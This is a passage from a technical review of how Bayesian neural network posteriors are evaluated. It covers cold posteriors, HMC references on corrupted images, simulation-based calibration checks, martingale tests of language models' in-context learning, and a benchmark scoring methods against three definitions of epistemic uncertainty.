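If w has variance 1, so does w′, because (1 − β²) + β² = 1. The proposal thus leaves a standard Gaussian unchanged. For regression with Gaussian noise, a suitable change of variables in the last layer makes the posterior over the weights approach a standard Gaussian as the network gets wider. Pezzetti and colleagues prove that the acceptance probability then approaches 1 for any fixed β below 1, so the sampler no longer needs tiny steps in wide networks. In their experiments, it also produced more effectively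 independent samples and better diagnostics than Langevin sampling, even for networks well short of the infinite-width limit. However, the guarantee is strongest for very wide networks, where the Gaussian-process formulas already give the posterior over functions.

Sommer and Rügamer argue that, thanks to such advances, sampling from a good starting point now takes about as long as the initial training, down from 10 or 100 times as long. Their examples reach 73 million sampled weights in an image classifier and 218 million in a version of the language model Llama 3, although the language model's loss on English text was worse than with ordinary training. They write that nobody can guarantee convergence for large Bayesian networks on a realistic budget, and that sampling "clearly remains an approximate method". They defend it as a better approximation than the alternatives and call for shared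 benchmark collections of posterior samples. These would at least let other researchers inspect the chains behind a reference before ranking methods against it.

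## Whether the exact posterior is the right target

Predictions from a network's exact posterior are the best possible on average if the prior and likelihood match the process that generated the data, but there is evidence that the usual choices don't. Researchers have often improved predictions by distorting the posterior. The HMC reference also classified corrupted images less accurately than the methods that evaluators compare with it.

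### Cold posteriors

One way to distort a posterior is to raise it to a power and rescale it:

p_T(θ|D) ∝ [p(D|θ) p(θ)]^(1/T)

The ordinary posterior has a temperature T of 1. A cold posterior has T below 1 and is narrower, and a warm one has T above 1 and is wider. Strictly speaking, a tempered posterior raises only the likelihood to the power 1/T, not the prior. The distinction matters little with the usual Gaussian prior, since a cold posterior with prior variance σ² is the same as a tempered one with prior variance Tσ².

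With a uniform prior and three heads in four tosses, the posterior for the coin's probability of heads is Beta(4,2). At temperature T = 1/10 it becomes Beta(31,11), which is the correct posterior after 30 heads in 40 tosses. The standard deviation falls from 0.178 to 0.067 without any new tosses. If coins' probabilities of heads followed the uniform prior, this false confidence would worsen predictions on average.

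Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, found that a 20-layer residual network sampled at temperature T = 1, which corresponds to the exact posterior, predicted worse on CIFAR-10 than a single network trained in the ordinary way. Accuracy and log loss improved markedly below T = 1/10 and were still better at T = 1/10,000. On the IMDB film reviews, the best temperatures lay between about 0.01 and 0.2. This improvement at temperatures below 1 is called the cold posterior effect. Wenzel and colleagues also found that many earlier papers on Bayesian neural networks had used low temperatures, in one case because of a programming mistake.

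They first checked whether their stochastic-gradient sampler was causing the effect. On synthetic data generated by small networks drawn from the prior, T = 1 was best for both their sampler and HMC. Changing the batch size on the real datasets didn't remove the effect. They concluded that the sampler was accurate enough and suspected that the prior was the cause.

### Data augmentation

Researchers usually train image classifiers on randomly flipped and cropped versions of each image, a practice called data augmentation. Izmailov and colleagues reran the CIFAR-10 experiment using Wenzel and colleagues' code, with and without augmentation and with two kinds of normalization layer.

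| Normalization | Augmentation | Accuracy, T = 1 (%) | Accuracy, T = 0.1 (%) | Log loss, T = 1 | Log loss, T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | Yes | 87.5 | 91.1 | 0.376 | 0.282 |
| Filter response | Yes | 85.5 | 89.6 | 0.434 | 0.317 |
| Batch | No | 86.9 | 85.2 | 0.401 | 0.479 |
| Filter response | No | 84.3 | 80.8 | 0.471 | 0.574 |

Cooling the posterior helped with data augmentation and hurt without it. This is probably because random alterations make the sampler average the log-likelihood over an image's versions, so if there are ten versions, each counts as a tenth of an observation. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that augmentation should instead act like extra data and narrow the posterior, which is roughly what a low temperature does.

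Turning augmentation off removes the cold posterior effect but lowers accuracy. The best accuracy in the table, 91.1%, comes from a cold posterior with augmentation, and no T = 1 posterior gets above 87.5%. Writing augmentation into the likelihood is not guaranteed to remove the effect. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) describes earlier work that did this in a principled way and still found the effect.

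Augmentation can't explain the IMDB result, because Wenzel and colleagues didn't use it there. Izmailov and colleagues ran HMC on IMDB at six temperatures from 0.03 to 10, and T = 1 gave the best accuracy and log loss. When they ran the original sampler code with its default settings, they got 85.5% accuracy at T = 1, whereas Wenzel and colleagues had reported 81%. The original IMDB result was therefore probably due more to the sampler's settings than to the posterior.

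### Labels cleaner than the likelihood assumes

Aitchison (2020), in *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks*, attributes the benefit of cold posteriors to the way people curate image datasets. The makers of CIFAR-10 told labellers to leave out doubtful images. In his simplified model, S people label each image independently, and the dataset keeps only images on which they all agree. The probability that all S choose "cat" is p(cat)^S, so the correct log-likelihood for that label is S times the usual one. This is equivalent to tempering with T = 1/S.

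Suppose one network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.6. A single label "cat" favours the first network by 1.5 to 1, while four unanimous labels favour it by 5.1 to 1. A standard likelihood counts the four labels as one and so understates the evidence.

Aitchison tested this on Galaxy Zoo 2, a set of galaxy images with about 50 volunteer labels each. He compared a random sample with one containing the galaxies on which volunteers agreed most. Lowering the temperature changed the test error by a factor of about three on the high-agreement sample, but by only about 20% on the random one. He randomly rotated the images in both samples, so augmentation alone can't explain the difference. On CIFAR-10, adding random errors to the labels weakened the effect and eventually reversed it.

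The effect also nearly disappeared when Aitchison trained on all of the roughly 50 human labels per image in CIFAR-10H. This result is weaker evidence for his explanation. Fifty labels strengthen the likelihood about fiftyfold, much as a temperature of 1/50 would, so they would help no matter why the likelihood was too weak. Aitchison acknowledges the similarity but replies that a Bayesian should condition on all the labels. He doesn't claim that curation is the only cause.

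Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues (2022), in *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification*, make a related argument about label noise. A regression model has a noise variance that the user can set, but the standard classification likelihood has no such setting. Take one training image, C classes and a uniform prior over the possible class probabilities. After one label, the expected probability of the labelled class is only 2/(C+1), or about 2% with 100 classes. A temperature of T raises it to

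(1 + 1/T) / (C + 1/T)

which is about 50% at T = 1/100. A real network's prior isn't uniform and connects different images, so these numbers only illustrate the problem. But CIFAR labels are nearly all correct, and a likelihood that expects noisy labels will fit them too loosely.

Kapoor and colleagues replaced the standard likelihood with a Dirichlet-based one that has an explicit noise setting. With this likelihood, the posterior at T = 1 performed at least as well as cold posteriors, even with data augmentation. This is the most direct evidence against the standard likelihood, because changing it made cooling unnecessary. The noise setting has much the same effect as the temperature, but it is a stated assumption about the labels that others can dispute.

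### The prior, the approximation and the state of the dispute

Wenzel and colleagues had a good reason to suspect the prior. A typical network drawn from it favoured the same few classes for every CIFAR-10 image, which is an implausible assumption about a classifier. But changing the prior's variance did not remove the cold posterior effect. Izmailov and colleagues tried three families of prior on IMDB and got accuracies between 86.3% and 86.9%. Kapoor and colleagues cite experiments in which heavy-tailed and correlated priors also did not remove the effect for convolutional networks trained with data augmentation.

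Cooling can also compensate for poor inference. Mohan and Scaife (2024), in *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for radio galaxy classification*, found no cold posterior effect with HMC, but with variational inference on the same galaxies the effect persisted with or without data augmentation. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (2026) gives a possible reason. In the Gaussian models it analyses, an approximation that treats the weights as independent can predict too much variance, and a suitably low temperature restores the exact posterior's predictions.

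Researchers still disagree about how much of the cold posterior effect remains to be explained. Sommer and Rügamer (2026) attribute much of it to augmentation and the classification likelihood rather than to a flawed target, and they defend simple Gaussian priors. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) still treats the effect as a challenge to both priors and inference, and cites evidence that removing augmentation doesn't eliminate it in every model. *Priors Matter* (2025) found that lower temperatures clearly improved a Bayesian form of Q-learning. Curated labels can't be the cause in that case, because the agent learns the value of its actions by trial and error.

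The evidence for image classifiers points mainly to the likelihood as the cause, but a single cause now seems unlikely to explain every case. The HMC reference on CIFAR-10 doesn't use augmentation, so it avoids the best-documented cause.

### The reference on corrupted images

Izmailov and colleagues also measured accuracy on the corrupted test images of CIFAR-10-C, averaged over all types and intensities of corruption. The table ranks the approximate methods by accuracy and by how often they predict the same class as HMC.

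| Method | Accuracy, corrupted images (%) | Rank by accuracy | Rank by agreement with HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGLD | 78.8 | 1 | 5 |
| SGHMC | 78.2 | 2 | 4 |
| Deep ensemble | 77.0 | 3 | 3 |
| SGHMC, cyclical steps | 76.4 | 4 | 1 |
| Variational inference | 75.4 | 5 | 6 |
| SGHMC, cyclical and preconditioned | 73.4 | 6 | 2 |
| Single network | 71.0 | 7 | 7 |
| HMC | 70.9 | – | – |

HMC had the lowest accuracy of all the methods. Its average accuracy was almost the same as a single network's, but the single network was better on heavily corrupted images. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings fell from 1 on ordinary test images to 0.18 on corrupted ones, or from 0.96 to 0.43 when total variation distance was used instead of agreement. An evaluator who used HMC as the reference here would learn little about which method classifies corrupted images well.

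HMC, the reference, was slightly better than the deep ensemble at detecting images from another dataset, although it was six percentage points less accurate on corrupted images. Izmailov and colleagues used the probability of the top class as a confidence score and measured AUROC, the chance that a random image from the other dataset gets a lower confidence than a random CIFAR-10 image. For images from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with different classes, HMC scored 0.857 and the ensemble 0.853. For photographs of house numbers, HMC scored 0.881 and the ensemble 0.853. A specialized detector reached 0.882 and 0.991 on the same two tasks.

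### Weights that the training data leave free

*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, offers an explanation. It starts with images of handwritten digits whose corner pixels are always black, with a value of zero. The weights attached to those pixels never affect a training prediction, so their posterior is the same as their prior. If noise brightens the corners at test time, each network sampled from the posterior multiplies that noise by random weights. Ordinary training with a weight penalty pulls the same weights to zero, so the single network it produces ignores the noise.

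A model with two inputs shows the mechanism:

prediction = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Suppose both weights have a standard Gaussian prior, x₂ is zero in all the training data, and there are enough data to fix w₁ at 1. The posterior for w₂ is still a standard Gaussian. At the test input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, every model sampled from the posterior predicts 1. If x₂ changes to 2, the predictions have a mean of 1 and a variance of 2² × 1 = 4. A single model trained with a weight penalty has w₂ = 0 and still predicts 1.

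In this linear model, the average prediction stays the same and only the uncertainty grows, which is reasonable because the learner doesn't know what x₂ does. If the sum then passes through a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, the average prediction at x₂ = 2 rises to 1.40, because large positive values of w₂ still count in full while the effect of large negative ones is cut off. The single model still predicts 1. In a deep network, such shifts pass through many layers and can change the most probable class.

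The same thing happens whenever some linear combination of inputs is constant in the training data. If two pixels are always equal, for example, the data constrain the sum of their weights but not their difference. In convolutional networks, the relevant dependencies are those within the small patches that the filters process.

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits. Along directions in which the training images hardly vary, the HMC weights had almost exactly their prior distribution, whereas ordinary training set them near zero. Noise along those directions made the HMC predictions worse but not the ordinarily trained network's. Noise along the directions of greatest variation affected both about equally. HMC also did worse with a residual network on heavily pixelated CIFAR-10 images, where its accuracy was 44% and a single network's was 69%. On ordinary images,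 HMC was over five percentage points more accurate.

The mechanism also explains why worse approximations can be more robust. The members of a deep ensemble are trained in the ordinary way, so their unconstrained weights shrink too. Variational inference with independent Gaussians can't represent a posterior in which the data determine the sum of two weights but not their difference, so it tends to give both weights narrow distributions. On digits with Gaussian noise, its accuracy was 62.5%, compared with 43.2% for HMC and 70.6% for a single network. Anchored ensembling, which Pearce and colleagues designed to preserve the prior's spread in unconstrained weights, would presumably share HMC's weakness.

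Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues propose a different prior for the first layer, which they call EmpCov. It uses the training inputs, but not their labels, to give weights a small variance along directions in which those inputs barely vary. In the example above, reducing the prior variance of w₂ to 0.01 would cut the predictive variance at x₂ = 2 from 4 to 0.04 and return the average after the ReLU to almost exactly 1. For a convolutional network on digits with Gaussian noise, EmpCov raised accuracy from 32.7% to 58.3%. It helped little against fog or changes in brightness, which shift the average pixel value and needed another prior. Lowering the temperature was less reliable, since it helped with some kinds of noise but hurt with other corruptions.

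Under the new prior, with a variance of 0.04, the model is also nearly as confident at x₂ = 2 as at x₂ = 0. That is an improvement if x₂ is a noisy corner pixel. But if x₂ is a measurement that matters and just happened to be constant during training, the higher uncertainty at x₂ = 2 under the original prior was a useful warning, and the new prior mostly removes it. We can't tell from the training data which case applies.

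### A narrow posterior around a wrong answer

A posterior can also be too narrow. Bayesian inference distributes probability among the functions that the model allows, and the model is misspecified if none of them matches the process that generated the data. Under fairly general conditions, the posterior then concentrates on the function with the smallest average KL divergence from the truth as data accumulate, even if that function is a poor approximation.

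Suppose x is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and y is x² plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. An analyst who knows the noise level fits a straight line with a broad prior. After 10,000 observations, the posterior is concentrated around the flat line y = 1/3. At x = 0, the posterior standard deviation of the line's height is 0.001, but the true mean is 0, so the error is over 300 times the stated uncertainty. HMC would sample this posterior easily, and its chains would pass every convergence check. If the analyst also had to estimate the noise, the estimated standard deviation would be about 0.31, and most of the misfit would be counted as aleatoric uncertainty.

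A neural network can easily represent x², so its misspecification is more likely to come from the likelihood, such as one that ignores how people selected the images. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues distinguish misspecification from the problem they study, in which their models contain a good solution that ordinary training finds, but the posterior stays too wide around it.

No single temperature corrects both errors. Wenzel and colleagues note that statisticians working on misspecified models have proposed temperatures above 1 to stop the posterior from narrowing too fast, whereas neural networks have usually benefited from temperatures below 1. Kapoor and colleagues endorse an earlier argument that every realistic model is somewhat misspecified, so nobody should expect T = 1 to be best or worry when it isn't. If they are right, there is also no special reason to treat the T = 1 posterior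 as the standard for good uncertainty estimates.

### What a match is worth

Knowing whether a method reproduces a stated posterior is still useful. Without the HMC run, researchers could have credited Bayesian averaging for the robustness of SGLD and deep ensembles on corrupted images. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that this robustness may instead be a sign of poor approximation. A method that matches the reference has correctly computed what the prior and likelihood imply, but the resulting posterior may still predict poorly. Wenzel and colleagues therefore question the value of ever more accurate approximations to such a posterior.

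Defenders of the Bayesian target reply that the remedy is a better model. The Dirichlet likelihood and the EmpCov prior are among the successes of this approach, and HMC predicted better than a deep ensemble on the ordinary CIFAR-10 images.

So far, though, researchers have looked for these repairs after tests with held-out labels or corrupted images revealed a failure. Those tests are the evidence that the repaired posterior is better, so measuring distance from that posterior can't replace them. A repair that works on noisy images also may not work on foggy ones. An evaluator who ranks methods by their distance from a reference posterior should therefore also report the reference's accuracy and log loss on the same inputs.

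## Simulation checks that need no reference posterior

A long HMC run takes enormous computing power, and agreement between its chains doesn't prove that they found the whole posterior. An evaluator can do without a reference posterior by drawing parameters from the prior, generating data from them, and checking whether the inference method recovers the parameters with the right frequency. This works for any model that someone can simulate, even if nobody can compute its posterior.

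### Ranking the true value among the samples

Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, turned this idea into a general procedure:

1. Draw a true parameter value θ₀ from the prior.
2. Simulate a dataset y from the likelihood, using θ₀.
3. Run the inference method on y and take L independent samples from its output.
4. Count the samples that are smaller than θ₀. This count is the rank of θ₀, a whole number from 0 to L.
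5. Repeat many times and plot a histogram of the ranks.

If the inference is exact, all L + 1 ranks are equally likely. This follows from the two ways of writing the joint probability of parameter and data:

p(θ) p(y|θ) = p(y) p(θ|y)

Steps 1 and 2 follow the left side. They are equivalent to following the right side, which means drawing the data first and then drawing θ₀ from the exact posterior for those data. An exact method draws its L samples from that same posterior, so θ₀ and the samples are L + 1 independent draws from the same distribution, and θ₀ is equally likely to take any position when they are sorted.

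*Simulation-Based Calibration*, part of the documentation for Stan, a widely used Bayesian modelling program, adds that uniform ranks imply correct coverage. That means 90% of the method's 90% intervals contain the true value over many simulations. This resembles calibration on observed labels, but it applies to parameters, whose true values an evaluator can see only in a simulation.

Testing a method on a single true value can mislead. Talts and colleagues give an example in which an unknown mean μ has a standard Gaussian prior and one observation y equals μ plus standard Gaussian noise. Suppose μ is 0 and y is 2.1. The exact posterior has a mean of 1.05 and a standard deviation of 0.71 (misprinted as 0.5 in the paper), so μ is 1.5 standard deviations from the mean. A faulty program that sets the prior and noise variances to 10 gives the same mean but a standard deviation of 2.24. The faulty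 program looks better because μ is then only 0.5 standard deviations from the mean.

### Reading the histogram

In the same model, the exact posterior for any y is Gaussian with mean y/2 and standard deviation 0.707. Suppose a method gets the mean right but reports half the correct standard deviation, 0.354. Its 90% interval is y/2 ± 1.645 × 0.354, or y/2 ± 0.58. The half-width 0.58 is 0.82 times the correct standard deviation, so the interval contains μ 59% of the time.

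The next table shows how this and other errors change the ranks when the method provides many samples. With an exact method, 10% of the true values fall in each tenth of the rank range.

| Method's error | Lowest tenth (%) | Average of the two middle tenths (%) | Highest tenth (%) | Coverage of 90% interval (%) | Histogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 10 | 90 | Flat |
| Standard deviation halved | 26 | 5 | 26 | 59 | U-shaped |
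| Standard deviation doubled | 0.5 | 19 | 0.5 | 99.9 | Humped |
| Mean too high by one standard deviation | 39 | 6 | 1 | 74 | Skewed to low ranks |

When the samples are too tightly clustered, the true value often falls outside them all, which produces peaks at the ends of the histogram. When the samples are too spread out, the true value usually falls near the middle. When they are too high, the true value ranks low among them. Correlated samples from a Markov chain also produce spikes at the ends, so Talts and colleagues keep only widely spaced samples from each chain.

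In tests of several methods, with 10,000 simulated datasets and 100 posterior samples for each dataset, HMC passed on a linear regression, while a variational method badly underestimated the slope. HMC failed on a hierarchical model of data from eight schools, but passed when the same model was written in terms of different variables. A method's result on one model therefore may not carry over to another, even when the two are mathematically equivalent.

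The evaluator must run the method once per simulated dataset. A hundred repeats of the HMC run on CIFAR-10 would take over six billion epochs, so this check is practical only for small networks or fast methods. The check also tests only one number at a time, which for a neural network could be the prediction at a chosen input, since individual weights mean little by themselves.

### A method that ignores the data

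A method can pass these checks without learning anything from the data. Suppose the prior is a standard Gaussian and the method returns it for every y. Its samples and the true μ then come from the same distribution, so the ranks are uniform. Its 90% interval, −1.645 to 1.645, contains μ in 90% of simulations, even though the correct posterior is narrower and shifts with y.

The errors cancel between datasets because 75% of the true values fall in the upper half of the ranks when y is positive, and only 25% do when y is negative. *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (Modrák, Moon and colleagues, 2022) avoids this cancellation by ranking a quantity that depends on both the parameters and the data, and recommends the likelihood p(y|θ). Exact inference still gives uniform ranks, but if the method returns the prior, the true value tends to fit the data better than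 the samples do. In the Gaussian example, the true value has a higher likelihood than a random draw from the prior 70% of the time, compared with 50% for a draw from the exact posterior.

Modrák and colleagues tried this on a model with two unknown means and three observations. By checking the likelihood, they needed only a handful of simulations to detect a method that returned the prior, while the ranks of the two means showed no problem. They could also detect a method that got each mean's distribution right but ignored the correlation between the means, as variational inference with independent Gaussians does. Detecting a method that ignored one of the three observations took about 20 simulations. When a method ignored one of 20 observations, the discrepancy was still small after 1,000 simulations, although checking the likelihood of the ignored observation alone revealed it fairly quickly.

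They also prove that for any incorrect posterior, some data-dependent quantity will fail the check. They construct one, the ratio of the correct posterior density to the method's density, but computing it requires knowing the correct posterior. In practice, an evaluator has to guess which quantities might reveal an error.

### Random reference points and total variance

Lemos, Coogan and colleagues (2023), in *Sampling-Based Accuracy Testing of Posterior Estimators for General Inference*, check all the parameters at once. For each simulated dataset, they pick a random reference point in parameter space and compute the fraction of the method's samples that are closer to that point than the true parameters are. If inference is exact, these fractions are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The test needs only samples and distances, so it works in many dimensions. With 500 simulations of a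 distorted galaxy image described by 256 parameters, the test accepted an exact sampler and detected a subtle bias in another.

The test can miss a method that returns the prior, depending on where the reference points are. Such a method passed when Lemos and colleagues chose the points independently of the data, and failed when they placed each point near the first observation. Their theorem guarantees a correct posterior only if coverage is right for every rule for placing the points, so their conclusion that the test is sufficient to prove accuracy is too strong for a test that uses one rule and a finite number of simulations. *Inverse Problems Conditioned on Observation Ensembles* (2026) applies the test to other samplers and includes the condition that the choice of points must be rich enough.

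Yu, Nott and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment and adjustment of approximate inference algorithms*, use the law of total variance:

Var(θ) = E[Var(θ|y)] + Var(E[θ|y])

The prior variance equals the average posterior variance plus the variance of the posterior means across datasets. In the Gaussian example, this is 1 = 0.5 + 0.5. For the method that halves the standard deviation, the right side is 0.125 + 0.5 = 0.625 instead of 1, so the check fails. Yu and colleagues correct the method by rescaling its samples around their mean until the two sides match, which in this example doubles the samples' standard deviation. With several parameters, the same equation holds for covariance matrices, so the check also covers correlations.

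A method that always returns the prior passes this check, because its two terms are 1 and 0. Yu and colleagues therefore keep only simulated datasets that resemble the real one. If we keep only datasets with positive y, for example, the true values of μ average 0.56 while the prior's mean is still 0, so returning the prior now fails. They applied the check to a neural-network model of hospital stays among 500 German workers, keeping 100 of 200 simulated datasets. It showed that a variational approximation underestimated the largest differences between workers. Adjusting the approximation substantially reduced its errors on simulated data.

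### Networks that output posteriors

Astronomers, physicists and biologists often have a simulator but no formula for its likelihood. In simulation-based inference, they can train a neural network on simulated pairs of parameters and data to output a posterior for any new observation. *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?* (Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues, 2021) measured the coverage of seven simulation-based inference algorithms, some of which don't use neural networks, on problems ranging from a toy model to gravitational waves from colliding black holes.

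They used between 1,024 and 131,072 simulations for training. For methods whose network handles any observation, they trained five networks at each size and measured coverage on at least 5,000 new simulated pairs. The other methods fit one observation at a time, so they repeated the whole procedure for 300 observations. Evaluating one of these methods took about 2,800 CPU days, compared with about 200 for a method whose network handles any observation.

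Every algorithm was overconfident on at least one problem, meaning that its regions contained the true parameters less often than stated. Overconfidence was usually worst with few simulations, but more simulations didn't always remove it. Averaging the posteriors of five networks trained from different starts consistently gave higher coverage than the average single network, but some of these ensembles were still overconfident.

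Hermans and colleagues argue that scientists should prefer posteriors that are too wide to ones that are too narrow, which may wrongly rule out the true value. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026) repeats this argument and notes that the field has since adopted score-based and other generative models. This standard favors ensembles, though, because the variance of an averaged posterior is the members' average variance plus the variance of their means. Any disagreement between the members' means therefore makes the ensemble's variance larger than the members' average.

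A very wide posterior is of little use to a scientist, yet a posterior that equals the prior has perfect coverage. Hermans and colleagues therefore recommend also measuring information gain, the average of log p̂(θ₀|y) − log p(θ₀), where p̂ is the method's posterior density. In the Gaussian example, exact inference gains 0.5 bits and returning the prior gains none. Doubling the exact posterior's standard deviation reduces the gain to 0.04 bits, and halving it reduces the gain to −0.66 bits, which is worse than ignoring the data.

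Information gain is log loss with the sign reversed and a constant added. As with labels, the difference between two methods' gains on the same simulations therefore estimates the difference in their average KL divergence from the exact posterior. This makes information gain better than coverage for ranking methods, but it requires a density, which many samplers don't provide.

### Testing a language model's predictions against each other

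In-context learning is a language model's ability to predict the next item in a series from the earlier items in its prompt. Several researchers have proposed that this is approximate Bayesian inference, but the model has no stated prior to simulate from. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tests a property that Bayesian inference has under every prior, as long as the order of the observations doesn't matter.

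Take the coin that landed heads three times in four tosses. With a uniform prior, the probability of heads on the next toss is 2/3. If the next toss is heads, the probability for the one after rises to 5/7, and if it is tails, the probability falls to 4/7. The average is

2/3 × 5/7 + 1/3 × 4/7 = 2/3

so imagining a toss doesn't change the prediction on average. This is the martingale property. A model that instead predicted 0.75 after heads and 0.6 after tails would average 0.7, which no prior over coins could produce. Passing is weaker evidence. A model that always predicts 1/2 satisfies the property, just as returning the prior passes simulation-based calibration.

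Falck and colleagues gave language models such as Llama 2, Mistral 7B and GPT-4 a series of simulated observations and had each model continue the series many times. They compared the results with a 95% band from a Bayesian model sampled in the same way. After 50 coin tosses, most models stayed within the band when generating 25 more, with GPT-4 the main exception. When generating 100 more, the models left the band more often. On Gaussian numbers, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on a series of simulated patients described in words.

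They also measured how much the frequency of heads varied between continuations, which reflects the model's epistemic uncertainty about the coin. For Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, this variation shrank more slowly with additional data than it would under Bayesian inference.

These results rule out exact Bayesian prediction in the settings tested, but failures on long continuations don't show that each prediction is far from the Bayesian one. A model with a 1% chance of a lapse at each step has a 63% chance of at least one lapse in 100 steps. Falck and colleagues recognize this problem, so they kept the continuations short and removed outliers. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) accepts that exact equivalence fails, but argues that a model's predictions can still have nearly the same total log loss as Bayesian ones.

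Later work found violations mostly in the first few steps. *The Future of Bayesian Prediction Is Prior-Fitted* (2025) reports this for networks trained on data simulated from a prior. The networks became slightly more certain over the first few generated points and then stabilized. In *From Drift to Coherence* (2026), Kim, Lee and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in the prompt. Its average probabilities drifted for about five answers and then settled. Starting the prompt with five independently sampled answers reduced the drift, and fine-tuning the model to match its own later predictions reduced it further.

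Less drift didn't always mean better calibration. On one set of commonsense questions, adding the five answers raised the expected calibration error from 0.127 to 0.197, though it lowered the error on two other benchmarks. Kim and colleagues conclude that the property is necessary for Bayesian inference but doesn't make a model well calibrated. *Martingale Score* (2025) adapts the test to written reasoning by checking whether a model's initial belief predicts which way that belief will change.

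### Data that come from the simulator

In all these checks, the data come from the stated model or, in the martingale test, from the language model itself. Modrák and colleagues note that simulation-based calibration cannot detect a mismatch between the model and the process that generates real data. The analyst who fitted a straight line to points on a curve would pass the check, because the simulated data would come from straight lines. Hermans and colleagues also assume a perfect simulator, so their coverage figures may be too optimistic for real observations.

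The guarantee also holds only on average over the prior, as *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) points out. In the Gaussian example, the exact 90% interval contains μ 98% of the time when μ is 0, but only 63% of the time when μ is 2. Values near 2 are rare under the prior, so the average is still 90%. If real problems tend to have values near 2, the intervals will often miss μ even though the inference is exact.

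This is a serious limitation for Bayesian neural networks because their usual priors produce unrealistic data. For example, the networks that Wenzel and colleagues drew from such a prior favour a few classes whatever the image. A sampler could pass the check on labels simulated from those networks and still miss much of the posterior for real labels. Keeping only simulated datasets that resemble the real one would make the check more relevant, but with such a prior almost none would qualify.

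## One benchmark scored against three definitions of epistemic uncertainty

An evaluator can make simulated data somewhat more realistic by keeping the inputs of a real dataset and simulating only the targets. Wizgall and colleagues did this with 13 tables of real measurements on subjects such as concrete, diamonds and wine. They drew the targets from chosen priors, so they could compute the matching posterior and score 17 methods against it. They also scored the same outputs against two other definitions of epistemic uncertainty, which shows how much a method's evaluation depends on the definition.

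### Real inputs, simulated targets

The tables have between 4 and 21 input columns. For each task, the procedure is as follows:

1. Pick between 336 and 4,771 rows as training inputs, depending on the table, and set aside up to 1,500 other rows for evaluation.
2. Draw a function f* from a prior.
3. Add Gaussian noise of known variance to f* at the training inputs. A method sees only these inputs and noisy targets.
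4. Condition the same prior on the training data and draw 1,000 functions from the resulting reference posterior.

As in simulation-based calibration, using the same prior in steps 2 and 4 makes the reference posterior correct for the simulated targets, even if the prior describes the real targets poorly.

Wizgall and colleagues used three families of prior: Gaussian processes, sums of 200 regression trees (which give functions with sudden jumps), and Bayesian neural networks with one hidden layer of 50 units. They combined these with four noise patterns and two placements of the training data, which either covers the whole input range or leaves out the fifth of the table farthest from the average row. This gives 13 × 3 × 4 × 2 = 312 tasks, which they repeated with ten random seeds.

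Only the Gaussian-process posteriors are exact. The others come from Monte Carlo runs, which Wizgall and colleagues tested with the simulation checks described in the previous section. For each family of prior, the 90% intervals contained f* at about 90% of the evaluation inputs. Samples that don't depend on the data could also pass that check, so the researchers confirmed that the posterior mean followed f* closely. They discarded any neural-network run in which R-hat exceeded 1.05 at any evaluation input. These reference posteriors are much better tested than the HMC run on CIFAR-10, but the largest network has only 1,151 weights.

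### Three targets for one prediction

Suppose a model predicts a at some input, where the reference posterior for the function's value has mean m and variance s². Under squared loss, the three candidate targets are:

- posterior variance, s², the spread of the functions that remain plausible;
- regret against the realized function, (a − f*)²;
- posterior excess risk, the regret averaged over the reference posterior.

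Writing a − f as (a − m) + (m − f) and squaring gives a cross term that averages to zero, so

posterior excess risk = s² + (a − m)²

Wizgall and colleagues call the term (a − m)² the deployment gap. It measures how far the prediction is from the best one given the data and the prior. The posterior risk, which is the expected squared error on a new label, is the excess risk plus the noise variance.

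For example, suppose the reference posterior has mean 2 and variance 1, the model predicts 3, and the noise variance is 0.5. The deployment gap is then 1, the posterior excess risk is 2, and the posterior risk is 2.5. These values don't determine the model's own spread, such as the variance across an ensemble, which we set to 0.1 here.

| True value of the function | Regret | Posterior variance | Posterior excess risk | Model's own spread |
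|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0.1 |

Only the regret depends on which function generated the data. If the truth is 3, the model's prediction is perfect by luck, and Wizgall and colleagues object to regret because of such cases. Posterior variance avoids this problem but would be the same if the model had predicted 30. Posterior excess risk depends on both the lack of data and how bad the prediction is. Changing the prediction from 3 to 2 would halve it without any new data.

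The same split works for log loss, where the posterior variance becomes the mutual information and the deployment gap becomes the KL divergence from the reference's averaged prediction to the model's. In the earlier case of two equally plausible networks that give "cat" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the mutual information is 0.531 bits. A model that predicts 0.7 instead of the average, 0.5, has a gap of 0.126 bits and a posterior excess risk of 0.657 bits.

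Posterior excess risk is hard for a model to estimate for itself, because a learner that could determine the gap and its direction would correct its prediction. At best, an imperfect learner can estimate how large its gaps tend to be for a certain kind of input. Wizgall and colleagues therefore present posterior risk as a standard for evaluation, not as a new estimator. A method may fall short of a perfect score because it lacks information that was unavailable to it.

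### How the 17 methods scored

For each task, Wizgall and colleagues computed Spearman's rank correlation between a method's epistemic estimates and the target over the evaluation inputs. Rank correlation ignores scale, so a method whose estimates were a twentieth of the posterior excess risk everywhere, as in the example above, would still get a perfect score of 1. This is reasonable if the estimates are only used to pick out the most uncertain inputs, but not if they are used as error bars.

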